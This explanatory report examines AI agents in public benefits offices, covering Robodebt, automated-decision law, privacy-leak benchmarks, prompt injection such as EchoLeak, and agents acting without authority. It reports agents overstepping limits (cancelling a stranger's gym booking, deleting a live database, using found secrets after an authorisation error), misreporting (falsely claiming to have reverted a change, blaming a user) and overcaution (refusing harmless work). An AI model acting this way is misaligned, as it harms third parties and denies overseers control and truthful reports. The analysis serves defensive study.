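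### Robodebt: one unlawful rule, 794,000 debts

The main precedent for large-scale unlawful automation is Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government claimed to find benefit recipients who had under-reported their income. Robodebt was software that applied a fixed rule, not an AI agent.

The rule divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 to get an income for each fortnight (Information Age, *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*). But benefit entitlement depended on what people had actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a casual worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. The rule would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. She would appear to have been overpaid, even if she had reported every dollar correctly.

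In LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, the lawyer Joel Townsend explained that the agency could recover money for a past fortnight only if it was satisfied that the person had been overpaid in that fortnight, which it could not establish from an annual average. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, adds that the scheme reversed the burden of proof by making recipients disprove debts for which the government had no adequate evidence.

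Drawing on the Royal Commission's report, Carney counts 794,000 false debts and 526,000 people affected. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Australian Senate committee report that called for a Royal Commission, had given lower figures of A$1.73 billion in debts and about 433,000 people affected, of whom about 381,000 were pursued for almost A$752 million. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. Carney puts the total cost at A$2.4 billion, including that settlement and its associated costs.

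Robodebt raised about 20,000 debts a week, roughly as many as human staff had raised in a year, so a mistake could affect far more people in the same time.

The scheme began with a pilot in 2015 and faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the government persisted with it until November 2019. Some recipients won their cases before a tribunal, but this did not stop the scheme. Carney attributes its end to a court ruling on a point of law.

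#### What carries over to agents

The need for evidence in each case also applies to AI agents. An agent that treats a typical income as a claimant's actual income repeats Robodebt's error, even if it reaches the figure by reading documents instead of dividing by 26. Agents also share Robodebt's speed and the danger of making claimants disprove whatever the software has produced.

An agent's errors may have a different source from Robodebt's. People chose Robodebt's averaging rule and the software applied it as designed, so checking the written rule would have exposed the problem. An agent can be given a lawful rule and still depart from it in, for example, one file out of fifty, for the reasons described in the previous section. Checking the written rule would not reveal those errors.

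An agent's errors could also be harder to correct than Robodebt's. Because Robodebt used the same method for everyone, a ruling against that method undermined all the debts based on it. A ruling that an agent overlooked one claimant's hospital letter would not show what it did in other cases. The office would have to search its records for similar omissions, and some affected claimants might never learn they had grounds to complain.

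A later Australian case involved benefit suspensions more like the one in the example. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that a government department had failed to update its automated suspensions and cancellations of unemployment payments to match changes in the law. According to Carney, the department promised in December to always involve public servants in these penalties. An agent could make the same mistake if nobody updates the regulations in its standing instructions.

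### Rules on automated decisions in late 2026

**Canada.** The Government of Canada tells departments to check, before they use an agent, whether the Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies. The directive covers systems that assist an official's judgement about a client as well as those that replace it, so an agent that only recommends a suspension can fall under it. Departments must assess a system's impact before using it, notify the people affected, explain decisions to them and give them a way to challenge the result. At the two highest of four impact levels, a person must make the final decision.

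The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The duties for high-risk systems include keeping logs, arranging human oversight and, for public bodies, assessing the effects on people's fundamental rights. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Data protection law and the ordinary rules on fair procedure still apply during the delay.

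**United Kingdom.** Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, used to prohibit software from making most decisions with serious effects on its own. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow more of these decisions subject to safeguards. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, have a human intervene and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, which many benefits files contain. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a benefit suspension may still fall under these rules if the officer approves every suspension without reading the file.

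Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, and agencies would explain their systems in plain language and publish the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

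Australia has made only partial progress on this. In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Carney says the announcement has too little detail for much optimism. A private member's bill would put the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation into law, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also include key details about automated decisions, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Automated Decision Making* (2025). A claimant could learn from such a policy that her benefits office uses an agent, but probably not what the agent did with her file.

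### Whether a small choice is already a decision

An office can reduce these legal risks by using the agent only for research and drafting and leaving the decision to an officer. But the agent still chooses which records to retrieve, how to order them and what to leave out of a summary. It is disputed whether the agent, in making those choices, exercises discretion that the law gives to the officer.

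One view treats an agent's intermediate steps as preparation for a decision. Officials have long relied on colleagues to assemble files, and the Government of Canada suggests using agents to retrieve and summarise documents for human decision-makers. Australian courts also tend to review final decisions. The trial judge in *Pintarich* quoted earlier case law to the effect that a conclusion reached along the way is ordinarily not a reviewable decision.

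Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument, which Carney describes, shows the consequences of this approach. It uses statistics to assign unemployed people to different employment services. The assignment affects how much help they get and what they must do to keep their payments, but a tribunal cannot review it because it is not final enough.

The opposing view is that preparation can settle the outcome. An officer's decision on whether a claimant made reasonable efforts to find work may depend on which job applications the officer sees. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) lists "reasonable efforts" among its examples of discretionary or evaluative decisions. Parliamentary committees closely examine bills that would automate such decisions. They also look for software that restricts an official's discretion by applying fixed criteria to cases that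 need individual consideration. An agent could restrict discretion this way without making the final decision, for example by labelling every late reply "non-compliant".

A heavy workload makes this more likely. The Government of Canada warns that employees under pressure may treat an agent's recommendations and rankings as decisions. An officer with 160 files may read the summary and open the original documents only when something looks wrong.

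The EU AI Act falls between these views. It can exempt an AI system that performs only a preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. An agent that only sorts documents by date might qualify for the exemption, but one that uses a claimant's records to assess her finances or reliability probably would not.

A claimant does not always need to show that the agent's choice was itself a decision. Suppose she phoned to say her daughter would write next week, the agent left the call out of its summary, and the officer suspended her payment. If the law required the officer to consider the call, she can challenge the suspension because the officer ignored a relevant matter. Whether the agent's choice counts as a decision matters more when no reviewable decision follows, as with the classification tool, or when the agent puts a request so far down a queue that nobody reads it.

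Either way, the claimant has to find out what happened. The office can make that possible by keeping the original file and a record of what the agent searched for, retrieved and left out. The officer should also be able to open the file herself before she decides, because finding out about the missing phone call later will not help the claimant pay this month's rent.

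## How agents disclose confidential data

A claimant's landlord writes to the benefits office to ask when it will pay her October rent. She has allowed the office to tell him only the dates and amounts of rent payments. According to a note in her file, the rent will go out on 12 October, later than usual, because she was in hospital and returned a form late. The agent replies that he can expect the money on 12 October, as his tenant's hospital stay delayed the paperwork.

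The landlord learned about his tenant's health even though nobody attacked the office, and the agent understood the letter and opened only a file it had permission to open.

### Where a file can escape

The agent starts by searching for the claimant's name. A search often returns whole documents, so the agent may receive her medical report and bank statements along with the payment date. Nothing has left the office yet, but all of it is now in the text the model uses to write its reply. Broad permissions let the agent retrieve even more. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person who asked.

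An agent can also disclose confidential information by combining records that reveal little on their own. Suppose a claimant's file contains travel claims for the same bus route every Thursday and a request not to phone on Thursday afternoons. The route ends at a dialysis clinic. An agent arranging a home visit could write that the claimant is free except during her dialysis, although no document in the file mentions dialysis. A filter that blocks medical records would not prevent this, because none of these records is medical.

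An agent may send confidential data to the wrong person, for example if two tenants share a surname and the agent picks the wrong landlord. It may also send data to the correct person for a purpose that isn't permitted. A landlord is allowed to know when the rent will arrive, but not to use the office to find out whether his tenant has a new job.

Copies of confidential data can remain after the agent has sent its reply. An agent with memory might store the dates of the hospital stay to avoid reading the file again. If several agents or colleagues share that memory, the note could appear in another case, to people without access to the file. In a law firm, it could reveal one client's secrets in another client's matter. Logs also keep a copy if they record what each tool returned. *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), a report for public bodies by Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre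 (NCSC-IE), warns that logs and outputs can leak if nobody deletes them when an AI system is taken out of use.

A confidential file may also leave the office through a tool or supplier. The model often runs on another company's servers, and the agent may use an outside translation service or search engine. Data protection law allows an office to use suppliers under a suitable contract, so such a transfer is not automatically a breach. A web search for a claimant's name and illness would be much harder to justify. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a faulty tool can leak data without anyone noticing.

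### Why access rights are not enough

The agent passes the permission check because it needs the claimant's file to find the payment date. But the check does not cover which facts the agent may then put in a letter to a landlord. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that fixed checks on roles and permissions often miss the context in which an agent makes its decisions.

Officials have similar access rights. An officer can open the same file, but she knows not to tell the landlord about the hospital stay. The office relies on her judgement as well as on access rights to keep such information confidential. An agent without that judgement can pass information to people who could not have opened the file themselves, which is one form of the confused deputy problem.

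The office could restrict the agent to payment records while it answers landlords. The agent then couldn't read the medical report, but it could still see the mention of the hospital in the note about the payment date.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity describes the judgement the agent lacked. Under the theory, information stays subject to the rules of the setting in which someone shared it, and passing it on is wrong if doing so breaks those rules. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists five elements that determine whether sharing information is appropriate. The table applies them to the hospital stay.

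| Element | Claimant informs the office | Agent informs the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Person concerned | Claimant | Claimant |
| Sender | Claimant | The office's agent |
| Recipient | Benefits officer | Landlord |
| Type of information | Health | Health |
| Condition for sharing it | The office needs it to handle her benefit | Her consent covers only payment dates and amounts |

It can be appropriate to include a fact in one reply and wrong to include it in another. If the agent prepares the file for the officer who decides whether to excuse the late form, it should include the hospital stay, because leaving it out could make the decision unlawful. An office therefore cannot solve the problem by labelling the hospital stay "secret" and hiding it from every output.

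People do not always agree on what a setting allows. When Fu and colleagues asked people to judge which facts were suitable to share, their answers matched the study's labels in 82.5–95% of cases. Contextual integrity is also not a legal test. An officer might think it kind to mention the hospital stay so that the landlord will be patient, and many people might agree. The office would still need a lawful basis for telling the landlord, and data protection law generally limits disclosure to what is necessary for a specified purpose.

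### Tests of accidental disclosure

Agents might not treat information as confidential unless someone tells them to. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) gave agents access to an invented company's records, then asked them for information they should have refused to provide, such as another customer's phone number, internal sales figures or unpublished pricing rules. With ordinary instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 2.9% of these requests in the tests with business customers.

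When the researchers then added a rule to decline requests for sensitive information, refusal rates in single exchanges rose to between 1.7% (Llama 4 Maverick) and 62.9% (GPT-4o mini). Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the nine models at the ordinary customer tasks in these exchanges, went from refusing 0.4% of requests to 24.2%, but its success on those tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. With the same rule, seven of the nine models refused less often in longer conversations than in single exchanges. Actual disclosure may have been less common than the low refusal rates suggest, because an agent that failed to refuse may also have failed to find the requested information.

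The landlord's request was proper, but the agent added something he had not asked for. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested for this kind of disclosure with 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and a site for programmers. Each task came with a document, such as a chat or email thread, that contained private details the agent did not need. In one example, an agent had to approve a colleague's code, and the public comment it wrote also mentioned another colleague's upcoming absence. A language model checked every action for such leaks.

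| Model | Tasks with a leak | After a privacy instruction with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% |

The instruction reduced task success by about two to six percentage points, often because an agent refused harmless work. Leaks also depended on the kind of output. Without the instruction, at least one agent leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that required writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that required adding a product to a wish list. An agent that writes letters to landlords is therefore probably riskier than one that only selects a status from a menu.

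Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked five of the models directly whether they should share the private details. GPT-4o scored 91.5% for privacy when asked, but only 63.8% when it carried out the tasks. The paper reports a large gap for all five models, but it appears to have used their task-success scores instead of their privacy scores in the comparison. With the privacy scores from the main results, the gap remains large for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and almost disappears for GPT-4 Turbo, while both Llama models score higher on the tasks than when asked. Asking a model about privacy is therefore an unreliable test of how it will act, and can make it look better or worse than it is.

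Fu and colleagues created 125 workplace scenarios in which an agent had to write to a colleague, a manager or someone outside the organisation. The agent's sources normally contained four facts the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see. GPT-5 disclosed at least one private fact in 27.8% of cases and conveyed 93% of the necessary facts. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest disclosure rate, 15.8%, but conveyed only 53% of the necessary facts. Grok-3 had the highest disclosure rate, 50.9%.

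A general instruction to withhold sensitive information reduced GPT-5's disclosure rate to 21.3%, but the share of necessary facts it conveyed fell to 81%. Disclosure increased when the user asked for a thorough answer, and nearly doubled from the original rate when the user listed relevant sources for the agent. A manager who writes "check her medical and payment records and give him a full answer" could cause a leak without meaning to.

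#### Results for current models

The models in those three studies date from 2024 and 2025. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 265 scenarios, some in public administration. In each scenario, agents gathered the relevant facts and then applied fixed rules to make a decision, such as whether a patient could leave hospital. All the agents had strong instructions to protect privacy, and every task was possible without revealing anything unsuitable.

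The table compares one agent that could see everything with a group of agents that each held one person's information and had to ask the others for the rest.

| Model | One agent: unsuitable facts shared | One agent: necessary facts found | Separate agents: unsuitable facts shared | Separate agents: necessary facts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 90.6% | 11.9% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 97.0% | 9.2% | 53.9% |
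| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 97.9% | 19.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 98.0% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 98.7% | 11.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 43.0% | 94.6% | 17.3% | 49.8% |

The researchers measured what agents passed on while gathering information and counted a fact as shared if it got through in any of three attempts. These figures therefore do not show how often private facts would appear in a finished letter. The separate agents leaked less, largely because they shared less of everything, including what the task required.

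Disclosure depended most on the kind of fact. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed personal details unrelated to the task only 0.2% of the time. It disclosed private details attached to a necessary fact 35.7% of the time, and facts that looked relevant but had no place in the decision 42.9% of the time. For example, the agent would probably not tell a landlord about a tenant's religion, but it would be more likely to reveal a hospital stay that explains the tenant's payment date.

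Gupta and colleagues also gave the separate agents a mixture of private and shared memory. The share of necessary facts that GPT-5.6 Sol found then rose by 14 to 25 percentage points, depending on the privacy instruction. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong colleague's agent or memory also rose, from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%. Messages between agents contained fewer unsuitable facts, so an office that checked only those messages would have thought privacy had improved.

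All four studies used invented data, and none compared agents with officials doing the same work. Officials also disclose confidential data, for example by sending letters to the wrong address or saying too much on the phone. The studies show that current agents still disclose such data despite instructions not to, but they don't show whether an agent would disclose more than the person it replaced.

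### Prompt injection

The landlord's letter could also contain text telling the agent to do something the office never wanted. Ordinary software usually keeps commands separate from data. If someone types a command into the surname field of a benefits form, well-built software stores it as a strange surname. An agent receives the landlord's letter and the manager's instructions in one stream of text, without that separation.

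Developers can mark the letter as data and train the model to ignore orders inside it. This makes the model less likely to follow them, but the mark is just more text, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will ignore the orders. NCSC-IE says the fundamental vulnerability is that AI models cannot reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious content in the data they process.

A benefits office has to read claims, complaints and evidence from anyone, and a court has to read what both sides file, so public bodies cannot avoid injected text by accepting messages only from people they trust. Injected text can cause a disclosure if the agent that reads it can also reach confidential data and send it out. The benefits-office agent reads letters, opens files and sends emails, so it meets all three conditions.

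In 2025, researchers discovered a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's documents and email. According to NCSC-IE, an outsider could send a user an email containing instructions for Copilot, and the user did not have to click anything. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a question, it could send private information from earlier chats to the outsider's server.

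Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install an update, and said it knew of no affected customers. The fix blocked this attack but did not remove the underlying weakness in language models. EchoLeak also shows that an assistant can leak data even when the user has only asked it a question, if it can retrieve private material and contact an outside server.

### Tests of injection

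*AgentDojo* (2024) tests how agents behave when someone has planted instructions in the material they read. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, set in an office, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations in AgentDojo, each pairing a harmless request from the user with a goal the attacker wants the agent to carry out. The planted text appears where the agent would normally find outside material, such as in an email or a file.

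After each run, a program checks the simulated system for actions such as sending an email or transferring money, so the result does not depend on another language model's opinion. Testers can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request to see whether it can do the task. Otherwise, an agent that was unable to forward a calendar would appear as secure as one that recognised the attack.

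*AgentDojo* describes the attacks in its original test as relatively simple. A good score shows that an agent resisted those attacks, but an attacker may try others. A low failure rate is also less reassuring for prompt injection than for accidents, because an attacker can keep trying. If each malicious letter had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who sent 300 different letters would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

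A newer test, AgentDyn, uses longer and less predictable tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) explains that the test also includes helpful instructions from third parties. This matters in official work because letters often contain legitimate requests. For example, a landlord may ask the office to send its reply to a new address. An agent that ignored every request in an incoming letter would be safe from prompt injection but could not do its job.

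In the attacks studied in *GapLeak* (2026), telling agents to use only what they needed reduced disclosure but did not prevent it, and made them less successful at their tasks. The agents could still access the more sensitive sources.

### What the law requires after a breach

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers accidental disclosure as well as theft, so the office may have to report that the letter went to the landlord. The UK GDPR sets the same basic duties.

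| Who must notify whom | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The office notifies the data protection authority | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach | Unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk |
| The office notifies the people affected | Without undue delay | If the breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk, with limited exceptions |
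| A supplier that handles data for the office notifies the office | Without undue delay after becoming aware | No minimum level of risk |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only when the risk is high. The existing rule applies unless the proposal becomes law. Public bodies in the EU may also have to report serious incidents under NIS2, a separate cyber security directive.

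Suppose the agent sends its reply on Friday evening and an officer discovers the mistake at nine on Monday morning. The 72 hours run from the discovery, so the report is due by nine on Thursday morning. Whether the office must also tell the claimant depends on how much harm the disclosure could cause her. A landlord who has her health information could use it in decisions about her tenancy, which is a good reason to tell her.

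The report to the authority must describe the breach, its likely consequences and what the office is doing about it. Where possible, it must also give the approximate numbers of people and records affected. The office can supply missing details later. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it does not have to report.

### Why logs may not show what the agent disclosed

A log may record that the agent opened the claimant's file and sent an email, but not which facts from the file the agent included. Even if the office kept the email, a search for "hospital" would miss a sentence saying that the claimant "was away for treatment".

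The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents' logs can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured, so the entries that matter are hard to find. Tools may also act outside the part of the system that the office monitors. If the agent sent a file to a translation service, the office's log might show the request but not how many copies the service made or who read them. The office could not establish these facts by asking the agent afterwards.

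Many public bodies may not collect the right records. NCSC-IE found that few of the eight Irish government departments and four agencies that answered its survey had monitoring designed for AI. With only twelve respondents, the survey gives a rough picture at best.

More detailed logs would help, but they create another store of confidential data. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. For the landlord's letter, that record could include the claimant's whole medical report. The office would have to restrict access to the log as carefully as access to the file, and delete the log once there was no reason to keep it.

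The most useful record is often an exact copy of each message the agent sent, with the recipient and any attachments. If the agent answered 300 landlords before anyone noticed the problem, an officer could check those copies for private details. At five minutes per message, the check would take 25 hours, so one officer working eight-hour days could not finish before the 72-hour deadline.

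## How agents come to act without authority

The benefits-office agent's account allows it to suspend a payment, although only the designated officer has the authority to do so. An agent can come to act without authority in three ways. It may use permissions that go beyond its authority. Someone who lacks the agent's permissions may get it to use them on their behalf, which makes the agent a confused deputy. Or the agent may be refused an action and look for another way to reach its goal.

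| Route | Example in the benefits office | What the access log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Excess permissions | The agent suspends payments to claimants who have not replied | A command from an account that may alter payments |
| Confused deputy | A claimant's letter tells the agent to mark her review complete, and it does so | A command from an account that may change a case's status |
| Way round a refusal | The register rejects a change, and the agent makes it through an account meant for another purpose | A refusal, then an accepted command under another name |

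### Permissions wider than authority

Offices have an incentive to give agents wide permissions, because an agent that lacks one has to stop until somebody grants it or does the step by hand. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the open-source agent OpenClaw is most useful with complete access to its user's digital life, including the inbox, the calendar and the programs on the computer. An office may also copy an experienced officer's account to save time, which gives the agent every permission she has collected over the years but not her judgement about when to use them.

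The Australian Signals Directorate says agents get excess permissions through misconfiguration, overly broad access rights and unintentionally inherited roles. One of its examples is an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

An instruction can narrow an agent's authority without changing its permissions, as happened with the email agent that deleted Summer Yue's messages. When the instruction failed, nothing else prevented the deletions. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue writes that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

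Excess permissions can also cost money. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked the programming agent Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise database at $375 a month, duplicated other services and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later, from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. His account had permission to buy the larger database, and he had set no price limit, so it is hard to say where the agent's authority ended. A public body usually has written spending limits, so the same purchase there could be clearly unauthorised.

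### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem arises when a program checks what its own account may do but not what the person making the request may order. Let A be the set of actions the agent's account allows, and R the set of actions the requester has authority to order. An ordinary access check tests only whether the requested action x belongs to A. To protect against a requester who lacks authority, the system would have to test whether

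x ∈ A ∩ R

so that an action goes through only if it belongs to both sets.

Two hypothetical scenarios from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies show how the missing test matters. In the firewall-log scenario described earlier, deleting the logs is in A because the agent can write to the whole file system, but it is not in R because the insider who asks for the deletion has no authority to order it.

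In the procurement scenario, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can approve purchases and write to suppliers. Staff review these permissions only when they first install the agent. Over time, other agents rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the procurement agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because every command comes from the trusted agent's account.

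A check on the requester could stop the insider in the first scenario, because he types the request under his own name, but the attacker in the second never appears as a requester. The same problem arises when a claimant hides an instruction in a letter. The agent reads the letter while working for the manager, so a system that checked the logged-in user's rights would find the manager's and allow the action. Testing R therefore helps only if the system can tell whose request it is carrying out, which is hard when the agent receives letters and orders as one stream of text.

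The scenarios explain a mechanism but don't show how often it occurs. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that the mechanism can work in a real product.

### Looking for another way after a refusal

Conventional office software usually stops at an error or follows a fallback its programmers wrote. An agent's model receives the error message as more text and produces a next step. This is often useful, as when a file has moved and the agent searches for it. But "access denied" may mean that a password has expired or that the agent is not allowed to open the file, and the agent often can't tell which from the message. An agent that treats every refusal as a technical fault will eventually try to get past a limit somebody set on purpose.

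Al Hasan and Biswas collected several reports of agents acting without authority. In one, a developer asked Claude Code to find out why part of a service was returning an authorisation error. The agent used secrets it found on the developer's computer instead of asking for test credentials. This exposed the secrets in the logs of an outside service. In another, an agent changed files in a project outside the folder it was supposed to work in.

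An agent can also act after a person has refused permission. One developer was building a username filter that contained a list of offensive words to block. When the agent proposed a change, he selected "no" and gave it other instructions, but it deleted the code anyway. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute this to the model's safety training, which they say overrode the user's control. But the developer would have seen the same result if the interface had wrongly recorded his "no" as "yes", so his report is not enough to identify the cause.

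The paper also concludes that agents that cannot finish a task tend to modify things without permission or make false claims instead of stopping. It counts 155 unauthorised modifications among the reported failures in bug fixing. But people do not file a fault report when an agent stops and asks for help, so the reports show that agents sometimes carry on past a limit, but not how often they stop at one.

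### The gym booking in Melbourne

Assodigitale's *Agente AI prenota un posto a pilates e aggira il sistema* dates the best-known example outside a laboratory to April 2026. Andrew, an AI technologist in Melbourne, was using OpenClaw with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to book gym classes. The agent found that it could reserve places months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the agent said it had already cancelled the first person's place on the list, as a test, and that Andrew was now third.

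The booking software checked who was making a reservation or joining a waiting list, but it did not check whose booking someone was cancelling. Andrew told the agent to put the other customer back, but the agent reported that the software would not let it act for another user. The customer would have to rejoin at the back of the list, and nobody appears to have told them what had happened.

| Action | Did the software let the agent do it? | Was it allowed? |
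|---|---|---|
| Reserve a place within the gym's booking period | Yes | Yes, Andrew had asked for it |
| Reserve a place months beyond that period | Yes | No, the gym had set a limit |
| Cancel another customer's place | Yes | No, neither the customer nor the gym had agreed |
| Put the other customer back in first position | No | Only with the gym's or the customer's agreement |

A missing check in a program can give an agent a permission nobody intended, but authority has to come from someone entitled to grant it. Andrew could authorise the agent to book or cancel classes in his own name. He had no right to give away a stranger's place, so the cancellation would have been unauthorised even if he had explicitly ordered it. The benefits manager likewise could not authorise the agent to suspend payments.

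Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, defines the boundary differently. In PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, he says that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions their original instructions do not explicitly set out. That description fits the cancellation, but it also fits much harmless work, since few people who ask an agent for a gym class list every page it should open. Asking who could have permitted the act better separates the cancellation from the harmless work.

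Commentators disagreed about who was at fault. The Next Web reports security researcher Florian Roth's view that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature offered, and so had directed the agent at the barrier. It contrasts this with a report by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, that the cancellation came before Andrew asked for anything. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and International Business Times UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* both say the cancellation came after his question. The order of events affects how much Andrew is to blame, but not whether the agent had authority.

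Criminal law may not cover this kind of act. International Business Times UK lists three offences in Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code for accessing or changing data without authorisation, one with a maximum sentence of ten years. All three require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised, and Andrew may have learned of the cancellation only when the agent told him. The article reports no charges. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that only a legal person can be liable, and that this could be the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model or the operator of the booking system.

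The story rests largely on Andrew's account and the messages he kept. According to Assodigitale, he later removed his blog post about it and declined an interview with the BBC. The company that makes the booking software told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a note on the incident, relying on the ABC's report. The case clearly illustrates how permission and authority can differ, but its details are too thinly corroborated to rely on.

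A public body, like the gym, can also have somebody else's agent using its website. The directorate advises organisations with online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly and on a large scale. An OpenAI agent has already intruded into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. If the benefits office lets claimants change appointments online, it needs to check whose appointment each request would change, because a claimant's agent may try requests that the claimant would never think of.

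### Destructive actions and what agents report afterwards

In July 2025 an agent from the programming company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. Al Hasan and Biswas, who cite the case, say the agent had run unauthorised commands.

In a reported incident from September 2025, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed an existing configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer pointed this out, the agent claimed to have reversed the change and said that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the change was still there. The agent also added a component without checking that it would run on that service, which crashed the live system and forced an emergency return to an earlier version.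 The developer lost several hours.

This is the developer's account, and he was understandably annoyed. But a comparison of two files is easy to repeat, so he had good grounds for saying the agent's report was false.

An agent's later admissions need as much caution as its denials. In another case, an agent rewrote a working part of a program that its user had told it to preserve. When the program crashed, the agent invented a history of changes to explain it. It later wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." Like the reply from Yue's email agent, this is weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote it after the user had complained. Al Hasan and Biswas say they use words such as "deception" for patterns in what agents write and make no claim about intent, but they still quote admissions like this one when they explain why failures happened.

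In Melbourne, the agent reported the cancellation openly. It also drafted a message to the software supplier about the flaw and waited for Andrew to approve it. An officer who asks the benefits agent whether it has suspended any payments may get a true answer or an invented one, and she can't tell which without checking the payment system.

### Three counts of unauthorised acts

Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 fault reports about 13 programming models and tools to find out what goes wrong in everyday use. The reports came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Three language models voted on which reports described a safety failure. People then read the 789 selected reports and confirmed 547. The researchers also reviewed 185 published papers and sorted all the material into 33 types of risk. A report could count under several types.

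The most common type of failure was breaking an explicit constraint or instruction, which occurred in 221 of the 547 incidents (40.4%). Destructive operations occurred in 24.5% and bypassed access controls in 18.3%. The paper says these three types account for most of the failures, but one incident can have all three labels, so the published totals are consistent with a combined share anywhere from 40% to 83%. The researchers rated 326 incidents, almost 60%, as high or critical severity.

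The 40.4% is a share of confirmed failures. Nobody knows how many sessions the 221 incidents came from. Agents broke an instruction in about 2% of sessions if there were 10,000, and in about 0.002% if there were ten million. Al Hasan and Biswas overlook this in some of their conclusions, such as the claim that giving an agent power to change things significantly increases the likelihood of a breakdown. Most reported failures occurred in tasks such as bug fixing and configuration, but programmers may use agents mostly for those tasks. In their section on limitations, Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they cannot estimate the probability of failure per task.

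The category is also broader than unauthorised operations, because it includes any disregard of a direct instruction. An agent that leaves out a feature its user asked for has disregarded an instruction but hasn't exceeded its authority. Bypassed access controls, at 18.3%, are closer to what this section means by acting without authority.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 698 incidents of AI systems misbehaving in more than 183,000 public transcripts, or about one incident for every 260 transcripts. People choose which transcripts to make public, and they are more likely to post one in which an agent deletes an inbox than one in which it files the inbox correctly, which would push the rate up. Confidential work would push the rate down or leave it unchanged, since an official who finds that an agent has altered a claimant's file is unlikely to publish the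 transcript.

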